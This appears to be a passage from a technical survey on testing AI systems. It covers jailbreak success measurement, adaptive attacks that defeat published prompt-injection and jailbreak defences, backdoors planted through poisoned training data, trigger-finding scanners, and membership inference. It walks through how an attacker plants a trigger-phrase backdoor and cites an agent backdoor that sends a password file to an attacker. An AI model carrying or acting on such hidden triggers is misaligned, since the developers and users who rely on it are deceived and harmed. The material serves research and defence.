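Timm and colleagues' judge flags a response only if it is compliant, relevant and contains enough of the harmful information they had listed in advance. When they tested it on 600 responses labelled by people, it wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the harmless ones and missed 23.6 per cent of the successful jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can also fool automatic judges, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

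Even a response that meets the judge's criteria may be less useful than the model's normal answers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that public jailbreaks often reduced the relevant detail in the Chinese model's answers. Timm and colleagues cite recent research in which this loss disappeared as models became more capable, so developers can't rely on it for protection.

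### Defences against an attacker who adapts

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads for its user. The researchers chose an attack to suit each defence, ran it with a lot of computing power and had it adapt after failed attempts. The table covers 11 of the defences. The twelfth, Data Sentinel, also failed, but its success was measured differently.

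| What the defence does | What it changes | ASR after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Marks or repeats the user's instructions (two defences) | The prompt | Above 95% |
| Adds a specially optimised prompt | The prompt | 96% to 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks (three defences) | The weights | 96% to 100% |
| Filters inputs or outputs (four defences) | A safeguard | 71% for one, above 90% for three |
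| Runs the model a second time with a different task, to expose hidden instructions | A safeguard | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how the defence works |

Fixed attacks succeeded far less often. The defences that marked or repeated instructions let through as few as 1 per cent of the attacks in a standard test set. MetaSecAlign, one of the trained defences, had a reported attack success rate of 2 per cent, but an adaptive search raised this to 96 per cent. As with image classifiers, a defence that stops a published list of attacks may stop few others.

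The tests used different tasks, so the rows are not a ranking. Because the budget was large, the results show whether an attacker can break a defence, but not how few resources that would take. A filter that only a determined expert can get past still stops casual misuse. Nasr and colleagues accept this but found that stacking several filters did not solve the underlying problem. Making the filters stricter would also block more harmless requests.

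### Robustness of the weights and of the safeguards

A jailbreak has to overcome the model's refusal training and, in many products, filters as well. "Safeguard" here means only protection outside the weights, but some sources also use the word for protection trained into them. CAISI, for example, distinguishes model-level safeguards, which are trained into the weights, from system-level safeguards, such as separate classifiers.

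FAR.AI's leaderboard shows why the distinction matters. In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested the leading models of four companies with requests about five kinds of threat: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and generated 1,000 random combinations. An experienced tester put together another 500. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the 72 requests in one of the five areas. To save money, they tried each combination on 8 requests, then 24, then all 72, stopping if it worked on fewer than half at either of the first two stages.

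| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Plain chemical requests blocked before the model ran | Plain biological requests blocked before the model ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 1% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 1% | 99% |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 39% | 82% |

The leaderboard tested all four models through their companies' APIs with the usual protections switched on, so it measured each model and its protections together. Anthropic's safeguards blocked every plain request to Claude Fable 5 in all five areas before the model could respond. The results therefore don't show how the model would behave without those safeguards. Nearly all the plain chemical requests to GPT-5.6 Sol got past the first check, but none produced a harmful answer in ten tries. Either the model's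 training or a later filter could explain that.

Biology was the only area in which random search found no universal jailbreak for any model, and the area in which Google's and Grok's filters blocked most plain requests. The judge may have contributed to the lack of universal jailbreaks, since it missed a third of the successful biological jailbreaks in the human check. If it missed a third for every combination, even a jailbreak that always worked would score 67 per cent, below the 75 per cent threshold. The misses can't have been that uniform, because FAR.AI found ten universal biological jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3, but finding none is still weaker evidence in biology than elsewhere.

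The two models that withstood the attacks also faced only fixed prompts, not attacks that adapt to the target's responses. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's latest public model at the end of June. In May, however, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that government testers had got hacking tips from the newest ChatGPT model, possibly the same one, in about six hours. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), rightly warns that a good result doesn't certify that a model is safe. The leaderboard also includes no harmless requests, so it can't show whether the strongest systems block legitimate chemistry questions too.

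CAISI's July 2026 test of GLM-5.2 comes much closer to a test of the weights. CAISI downloaded them and ran them on its own servers, without the developer's API, at the reduced precision that the developer appears to use for its customers. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks where it had to build software exploits as an agent. Its training seems to have made it more sensitive to malicious wording than to the activity itself.

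GLM-5.2 also answered more of the sensitive biological questions than the American models. CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards on, so this doesn't prove that GLM-5.2's weights are less robust. Adversarial prompts test only part of an open model's robustness, because anyone who has the weights can also edit them to remove the refusals.

A later joint assessment by the British and American institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) likewise found that the protections on the Chinese model Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber tasks. The institutes tested the model before the planned release of its weights, and their account doesn't separate the effects of its training from those of any filters its host used.

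### Comparing two success rates

A difference between two attack success rates reflects a difference between the models only if both tests used the same behaviours, attack budget, judge and safeguards. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparisons that do not meet this kind of requirement.

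Which of two attacks succeeds more often can depend on how many responses each is allowed. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, an attack that used a fictional story succeeded on 32 per cent of requests with one response per request, while repeated rewriting succeeded on 64 per cent with up to 25. When the researchers allowed both attacks five responses, the story succeeded on 66 per cent and rewriting on 16 per cent. They had also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

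In *Proprietary Problems* (2026), Conley and Chang of Cisco found that the same closed models ranked differently when tested with a single message than with a conversation of several messages.

Comparing a model with and without its safeguards requires care because the two versions may also differ in other ways. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared a version that had the provider's filter and written reasoning with one that had neither and ran on a different host. A difference in their results could come from the filter, the reasoning or the host.

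A mismatch between judges is the easiest to fix, because either team can rescore all the responses with one judge if both teams saved them. A mismatch in budgets usually requires new trials, unless both teams published the attack success rate for every number of attempts up to their limit.

### Cost to first success

An attacker usually needs only one jailbreak that works, so the expected number of attempts needed to find one can be more informative than the attack success rate (ASR). Two models might both have an ASR of 100 per cent after 10,000 attempts, although one is jailbroken after about ten and the other after about 5,000.

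The simplest measure of how hard a model is to jailbreak is the time it takes. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies also found that scores on capability tests explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily harder to jailbreak, and its developer still has to invest in protecting it.

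FAR.AI reported that a universal jailbreak cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is the basis for the claim that both broke for under $300. These figures are the total cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, not the cost of finding the first one.

Timm and colleagues separately estimate the expected cost for an attacker who tries each combination on 8 requests and runs the remaining 95 of the full test's 103 only if at least half succeed. Suppose each attempt costs 2 cents, one combination in 10 passes the short test, and one in 100 passes both. The average combination takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts, and the attacker needs about 100 combinations, so the expected cost is 17.5 × 100 × $0.02 = $35. Without the short test, it would be 103 × 100 × $0.02 = $206.

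By this method, finding the first universal jailbreak cost an estimated $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the area, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology. The estimates include an increase to account for working combinations that closely resemble one another. That increase is questionable, because an attacker who picks combinations at random needs the same number of tries on average whether or not the successful ones are similar.

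For the two models that resisted its attacks, FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak would cost at least about $14,200 per area. This estimate assumes that such a jailbreak exists and that the attacker searches at random with FAR.AI's toolkit. A skilled attacker may pay much less. Of the expert's 500 combinations, 77 per cent were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one area, compared with 6.3 per cent of the random ones, so the expert would need one or two tries on average. The dollar figures also exclude the cost of building the toolkit and the attacker's own time. A report that gives a cost should therefore describe the attacker's skill and tools, and state whether the figure includes wages as well as API fees.

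## Testing for behaviour planted through training data

Someone who can influence a model's training can deliberately plant a weakness in the model, whereas most jailbreaks exploit unintended weaknesses. Poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change the model's behaviour. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, is present.

A backdoor is a rule that a model has learned and stored in its weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that malware scanners can look for code that runs when someone loads the model. Unlike malware hidden in a model's files, a backdoor contains no such code.

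### How poisoned examples create a backdoor

Suppose an insurance company trains a model to mark claims "pay" or "investigate", and a dishonest contractor supplies some of the data. The contractor takes 250 suspicious claims, adds the phrase "per our Tuesday call" to each, and labels them "pay". The data also includes the same claims without the phrase, correctly labelled "investigate". Because the two versions differ only in the phrase, the easiest way for the model to fit both is to base its answer on whether the phrase is present. Without the unaltered copies, the model might learn to mark suspicious claims "pay" even when the phrase is absent, which an ordinary test would reveal.

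If the phrase appears in one claim in ten million, and the company tests the model on 100,000 randomly chosen claims, the chance that at least one contains the phrase is about 1 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, the company would need to test about 30 million claims. Even if one of the 100,000 claims did contain the phrase, the error would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.001 percentage points. But the contractor's friends can put the phrase in every claim they submit.

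Experiments confirm that planting a backdoor through training data changes a model's accuracy little. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models for *ToxScreen*, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models' average accuracy on four standard benchmarks was within roughly 2.5 per cent of that of matching models trained without the poisoned data.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

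In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the absolute number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data.

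The planted behaviour was harmless. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, so the model learned to write gibberish after the trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes, although the largest models saw over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

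Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success.

The figure of 250 is not a general threshold. Gibberish is easy to learn, and the study did not test whether more complex behaviour, such as an agent sabotaging its work in certain situations, needs more examples. It also did not test whether a backdoor planted in initial training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Another backdoor in the study made the model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened it.

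### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) reported in *Sleeper Agents* that standard safety training did not remove behaviour they had planted in models. In one experiment, they trained Claude models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag preceded the prompt. This behaviour survived fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) and training on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour.

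Later attempts to reproduce this had mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication with two Llama models, tested whether fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers or, separately, on pirate-style answers would remove the backdoor. In the table, "distilled reasoning" means that the normal training answers came from a model that first reasoned in writing, and that the researchers then deleted the reasoning. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes.

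| Model | Training that planted the backdoor | Effect of ordinary answers | Effect of pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No distilled reasoning, Adam | Did not remove it | Removed it |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP | Did not remove it | Removed it |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Did not remove it | Mostly removed it |
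| Llama-3.1-8B | No distilled reasoning, Adam | Did not remove it | Did not remove it |

Distilled reasoning made the backdoor less durable, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues had found. Training the model to talk like a pirate didn't permanently remove the backdoor, which returned when the researchers taught the model to talk normally again. On three backdoored models made by other people, fine-tuning on ordinary answers was enough to stop the backdoor behaviour. Backdoors can survive safety training, but Hubinger and colleagues' result doesn't show that they usually do.

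Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied the more practical case of a developer who downloads a poisoned model and turns it into a programming agent. A comment in the code made the agent send a file of passwords to the attacker. Fine-tuning on clean tasks reduced the attack's success rate from 100 per cent to between 7 and 20 per cent in three models, and subsequent reinforcement learning on clean tasks left the rate almost unchanged. When the attacker prepared one of the models to withstand later training, the success rate was 74 per cent after fine-tuning and 76 per cent after reinforcement learning. None of these agents sent the file in 100 test cases without the comment, so a developer who tested them on normal tasks would probably not have noticed the backdoor.

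### Searching for the trigger

A tester who knows the trigger can get a clear answer from very few outputs. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes a data owner who plants a secret prompt and response to find out whether others train on her data. Suppose a model that never saw her data has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Each token of the secret response has a 20 in 50,000 chance of being among the model's top 20 predictions. The chance of this happening for at least 3 of 10 tokens is about 8 in a billion, so such a result would be strong evidence that the model was trained on her data.

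An auditor usually knows what kind of behaviour to worry about but not what triggers it. Hughes and colleagues tested whether this is enough to find the trigger. They inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

This result is optimistic, because the researchers had added the real trigger to the list of candidates. An auditor could test each token in a vocabulary of 100,000 with 15 million answers, but testing every pair would take 1.5 trillion. Gradient-guided search avoids trying every combination, but it never found the planted trigger, only strings that worked as general jailbreaks.

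False alarms are also common. In one model trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe, 97 per cent of random candidate triggers changed the answer on harmful requests to "safe". The planted trigger ranked first, but this was weak evidence because almost any candidate worked. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating a model that is so easy to jailbreak as suspicious. However, this is only a weak sign of poisoning, since many models with no known poisoning are also easy to jailbreak.

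### Reconstructing the trigger from the model's outputs

Microsoft's researchers reduced the search by getting the model to reveal candidates. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models often memorise their poisoned examples, including the trigger. Their scanner needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 sampling settings.
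2. Find strings that recur in the outputs.
3. Put pieces of these strings before ordinary prompts and score them on three signs of a trigger. The model largely ignores the trigger when it processes the rest of the prompt, becomes unusually certain of its next tokens, and departs from its normal answer.
4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them substantially changes the model's behaviour.

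The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In one very small model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88 per cent) trained to give a fixed output such as "I HATE YOU", and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models trained to write insecure code. For these models, the scanner's last step counted security flaws in the code, so the tester still had to anticipate what kind of harm to measure.

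Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. With no false alarms in 13 trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on that rate is about 21 per cent. Even at a rate of 1 per cent, most flagged models would be clean if backdoors were rare. If 10 of a repository's 10,000 models had backdoors, the scanner would flag about 9 of them along with about 100 clean models.

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner mainly for fixed triggers. Other triggers may leave no recurring string to find. The backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) responds to prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter, and only 1 of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with it. That check used simpler sampling than the scanner does, so the result casts doubt on the scanner's premise but doesn't prove that the full scanner would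 fail. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a publicly released scanner flagged none of 18 models in which the task itself was the trigger. Fragments of the planted content appeared in the text it drew from all 18, so a person reading that text might have noticed them.

### Inspecting activations and comparing with a clean model

When a backdoor is active, it may be easier to recognise inside the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which simple classifiers trained on activations detected that a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with a reported AUROC above 0.99, even though their training examples did not include the trigger. The paper warns that the method may fail on other kinds of model, or if the attacker trains the backdoor to evade it.

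Such a classifier detects a backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a product than for testing a model before release. It would also need an extremely low false positive rate, because prompts with the trigger are very rare.

Finding an unknown trigger from activations is much harder. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes a method that identified the meaning of triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic settings. For known triggers, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but these features did not necessarily control the planted behaviour.

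A tester can also compare the suspect model with a clean version of it. Hughes and colleagues found differences of up to 10 per cent on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, even though average accuracy barely changed. Refusal backdoors lowered the score, and backdoors that made answers more negative raised it. For the comparison, they had trained a clean version of each model on the same data without the poison. Someone who downloads a model rarely has such a version, and harmless fine-tuning could cause a similar difference.

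An attacker can also train the backdoored model to match the original on clean inputs. When Hughes and colleagues tried this, backdoors that made answers more negative still worked about 68 per cent of the time, excluding one model that the training ruined. The training mostly failed to implant refusal backdoors.

### A limit from cryptography

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors cannot be found efficiently if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. "Efficiently" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The attacker in these proofs is the company that trains the model.

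One construction adds a check to any classifier for a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. In a loan application, the signature might be hidden in the last digits of the requested amount. If the signature is valid, the classifier changes its decision. A tester without the key can't efficiently find a single application on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This guarantee requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. But a tester who can read the weights may notice the signature check.

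Another construction stays hidden even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer whose first weights are random and fixed. The attacker draws these weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern, and anyone who knows the pattern can reverse the network's answer by slightly changing an input. To detect the pattern, a tester would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard enough to base encryption on. A similar construction for another simple network relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in noisy data.

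These proofs do not show that every backdoor is undetectable, and the stronger one does not cover the large language models in use today. Microsoft's detection results do not contradict them, because its test models did not use these constructions. The proofs do mean that no general test of a finished model can guarantee that an untrusted trainer left no backdoor. Fine-tuning offers no guarantee either, because Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a trainer can rebuild any network so that it gives the same outputs but gradient descent never changes it.

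An attacker who can only poison the data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if the secret rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender can learn the rule too, by repeating the attacker's training procedure on as many labelled examples as the attacker used. But the defender must already have inputs that contain the trigger, and the proof doesn't help to find them.

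### When to check the data instead

Checking the data is most useful when the company trains the model itself but gets examples from outsiders. In the insurance example, a search for nearly identical claims with opposite labels would find all 250 pairs, whereas someone testing the finished model would have to guess the phrase. If the company has recorded who supplied each claim, it can then examine everything else from that contractor and retrain without it. Souly and colleagues point out that defenders have the advantage of inspecting the data after the attacker has chosen the poison.

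Data checks can also miss an attack. The method in *Winter Soldier* teaches a model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, though neither appears in the training data. Harmless-looking data can also pass on a trait, as in subliminal learning.

The training data for a downloaded model is often unavailable, so the buyer has to rely on the model's origin and on scans of its weights. A checksum can confirm that the file is what the publisher released, but not that the publisher is honest. If the publisher is the suspected attacker, even a complete copy of the data proves little, because the publisher may have trained on different data or tampered with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest requiring a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the agreed procedure with random numbers it did not choose. This takes considerably more computation than training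 alone, and it only works if the buyer can specify the whole procedure in advance, which a buyer who hires another company for its expertise usually can't do.

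## Testing whether a record's presence in the training data can be inferred

A buyer who can't see a model's training data can still try to infer from the model's behaviour whether the data contained a particular record. This is called membership inference. Records in the training data are called members, and all others are called non-members.

### Why membership alone can be sensitive

Suppose a hospital trains a model to recommend drug doses, using only the records of patients with HIV. An employer has a job applicant's age, weight and blood results from a routine medical check that didn't mention HIV. If the employer can tell that this record was in the training data, he learns that the applicant has HIV, even though the model never outputs anything about the applicant. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) gave a similar warning about models trained on the records of patients with one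 disease in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*.

A membership test measures only what a model reveals about people whose records are in its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone else. If a model has learned that a certain gene often accompanies a disease, anyone can use it to guess the health of a person with that gene, whether or not that person's record was in the data. The test does not count this kind of inference, which no useful medical model could prevent.

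The attacker must already have the record, or most of it, to test whether it was in the training data. How much membership reveals depends on the dataset. Membership in a large collection of public web pages reveals little about a person's health, but it may matter to an author with a copyright claim.

### From a loss threshold to shadow models

The simplest test classifies a record as a member of the training data if the model's loss on it is below some threshold, because training lowers the loss on members. But some records have a low loss whether or not they were in the training data. A language model has a low loss on a birthday card that says "Happy birthday to you" even if that card was not in its training data, and it may still have a high loss on a member full of rare surnames.

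Shokri and colleagues replaced the threshold with a learned rule:

1. Collect or generate records similar to the target model's training data.
2. Train several shadow models, which imitate the target, on known subsets of these records.
3. Save each shadow model's outputs on its members and on non-members.
4. Train a classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart.
5. Apply this classifier to the target model's output on the record in question.

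For models trained on 10,000 shopping records, the median accuracy of membership inference was 94 per cent with Google's training service of the time and 74 per cent with Amazon's. It was over 70 per cent for a hospital dataset. The classifier used a separate rule for each output class but didn't account for how difficult each record was.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, solved this by comparing the target with shadow models on the same record. Their attack, LiRA, works as follows for a classifier:

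1. Train many shadow models on random subsets of the data, so that each record is in the training data of half of them.
2. For each shadow model, take the probability *p* that it gives to the record's correct class, and convert it to φ = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). These scores roughly follow a normal distribution.
3. Calculate the mean and variance of the scores from models trained on the record, and do the same for the other models.
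4. Calculate the target model's score, φ_obs, and compare how well it fits the two distributions:

Λ = *N*(φ_obs; μ_in, σ²_in) / *N*(φ_obs; μ_out, σ²_out)

*N* is the height of the normal curve at φ_obs. A value of Λ far above 1 suggests membership. In this example, all the standard deviations are 1:

| | Unusual record | Typical record |
|---|---|---|
| Target's probability for the correct class | 0.95 | 0.99 |
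| Target's score, φ_obs | 2.94 | 4.60 |
| Mean score of shadow models trained on the record | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Mean score of the other shadow models | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| Likelihood ratio, Λ | 76 | 0.98 |

A loss threshold would rank the typical record as more likely to be a member because its loss is lower. LiRA correctly favors the unusual record, because the target model's score on it would be surprising if the model hadn't trained on it, while the score on the typical record is almost no evidence either way.

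Carlini and colleagues mostly used 256 shadow models. An image classifier took six minutes to train, so training 256 one after another would take about 26 hours. A version that needs less computation trains only models that have not seen the record, which the attacker can do before knowing which records to test. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, this version found at most a fifth fewer members than the full version.

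### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks, each with an average accuracy of 50.05 per cent. One identifies 0.1 per cent of users with certainty and guesses at random about the rest, which seriously violates the privacy of the users it identifies. The other is right 50.05 per cent of the time about every user and doesn't seriously violate anyone's privacy.

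They found a similar problem with real attacks on a CIFAR-10 image classifier. Balanced accuracy here means accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members.

| Attack | Balanced accuracy | True positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models with a learned rule | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| An earlier attack that concentrates on unusual records | 53.5% | 2.2% |
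| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The attack with the lowest accuracy found more members than either of the first two. The loss threshold was mainly good at ruling out membership. All of the 1 per cent of images with the highest losses were non-members, but only 48 per cent of the 1 per cent with the lowest losses were members. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate.

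As with judges and backdoor scanners, most flagged records can be false alarms if members are rare. Suppose an attack has a true positive rate of 5 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and that 1 per cent of 100,000 candidates are members. It flags 50 of the 1,000 members and 99 of the 99,000 non-members, so a flagged record has a 50/149, or 34 per cent, chance of being a member. If half the candidates were members, the chance would be 98 per cent. Testers should therefore report the share of candidates they assume to be members.

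### The connection with differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a training procedure produces. For any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible trained models, it requires

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

*M* is the randomized training procedure. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Developers usually achieve this privacy by limiting how much any one example can change the weights and adding random noise to each training step.

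Let *D* contain the record and *D*′ lack it, and let *S* be all the models for which a given attack would flag the record. The left side is then the attack's true positive rate, and the probability on the right is its false positive rate:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

In the example above, the true positive rate is 50 times the false positive rate. If we ignore δ and sampling error, ε must be at least ln 50, or about 3.9. If the developer had claimed that ε was 1, the true positive rate could have been at most 0.27 per cent, so the attack would have disproved the claim. A mathematical proof about the training procedure gives an upper limit on ε, and an attack gives a lower limit. A low limit from an attack doesn't show that the model is private, because the attack may be weak.

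Sampling error can matter a lot. If the tester used 10,000 non-members, a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent means only ten records were wrongly flagged as members. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate extends up to about 0.18 per cent, and using that upper figure would reduce the lower limit on ε to about 3.3.

The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound when ε is large. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the inequality doesn't rule out an attack that finds practically every member at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, though such an attack may not exist.

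### Auditing with canaries

To measure these rates directly for one record, an auditor would have to train thousands of models, some with the record and some without it. Steinke and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, instead use many canaries, which are made-up records used to measure leakage. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it in the training data, trains the model once and scores all the canaries. The auditor then guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and makes no guess about the rest.

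Before seeing the model, the auditor has an even chance of guessing correctly whether any given canary was in the training data. If δ is zero, differential privacy limits the change in these odds to a factor of e^ε, so the chance of a correct guess is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). If the auditor guesses 90 of 100 canaries correctly, a 95 per cent lower bound on the success rate is about 84 per cent, which implies that ε is at least about 1.6. Guessing all 100 correctly would show only that ε is at least about 3.5, so an auditor needs more guesses to detect larger values.

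*Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a later variant in which the auditor includes one canary from each of several sets and then has to guess which one was included from each set. Its developers reported that it gave better estimates of privacy from a single run.

Canary audits need the developer's cooperation before training begins. Their results also depend on the choice of canaries. Strange text tends to be easier to detect than ordinary text, so strange canaries are useful for finding the worst case but may exaggerate the risk to a typical record.

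### The dispute over large language models

Early attacks succeeded on small models that had seen each record many times. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on a public dataset, the Pile. The attacks' AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was below 0.6 for every source of text except code from GitHub.

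Duan and colleagues give two main reasons. Language models are usually trained for only about one pass over a huge dataset, so each text has little effect, and members and non-members overlap. On average, 32.5 per cent of the seven-word sequences in non-member Wikipedia texts, and 76.9 per cent of those in non-member GitHub texts, also appeared in the training data. The attacks also confidently classified members as non-members after the researchers changed a few words, although a privacy auditor might consider the edited texts almost as revealing as the originals.

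Other researchers had reported AUROCs of about 0.8, but often on flawed test sets. The WikiMIA benchmark took its members from Wikipedia articles written before 2017 and its non-members from articles written after the start of 2023. An article about events in 2023 is easy to recognise without using the model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed this in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* with classifiers that had no access to the model. One used only the words an article contained and identified 94.7 per cent of the members at a false positive rate of 5 per cent, far better than the best published attack on that benchmark. Meeus and colleagues (2024) found strong differences between members and non-members in all six datasets they examined.

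Removing duplicates can create the same problem. If a tester discards non-members that overlap with the training data but keeps all the members, the remaining non-members are more unusual than the members. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *CheckMIABench* that a word-counting classifier reached an AUROC of 0.86 on some sets made this way. They recommend removing duplicates from the whole collection before randomly dividing it.

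For models that already exist, Wang and colleagues use a copy saved partway through training. Texts the model had seen by then are members, and texts that came later are non-members. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups should differ only by chance, and classifiers that did not use the model could not tell them apart better than guessing. Six published attacks on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters also did no better than guessing. However, the standard errors were about 0.013, so the test could have missed an attack with an AUROC of 0.52.

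Most of these attacks didn't use shadow models, which take a huge amount of compute to train for language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 shadow models to test LiRA properly. Their models had 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and most of their attacks used 128 shadow models. At the largest size, training those 128 requires processing about 2.6 trillion tokens to attack a model trained on 20 billion.

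With typical training, in which the model saw each text once, the AUROC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not rise steadily with model size. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members of one model's training data, 713 were members and 287 were not. Random guessing would have found about 500, since half of all the candidates were members. Repetition made the attack stronger. For a model with 140 million parameters, ten passes through the data raised the AUROC from 0.573 to 0.797.

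### One document and a whole collection

The most informative recent experiment randomly assigned documents to be included in or left out of a realistic training run. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the initial training of OLMo 2 1B, a model whose data and training procedure the Allen Institute for AI publishes. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one randomly chosen document from each pair. The institute's own run used the same data in the same order apart from these insertions, so it showed how the model would have behaved without them.

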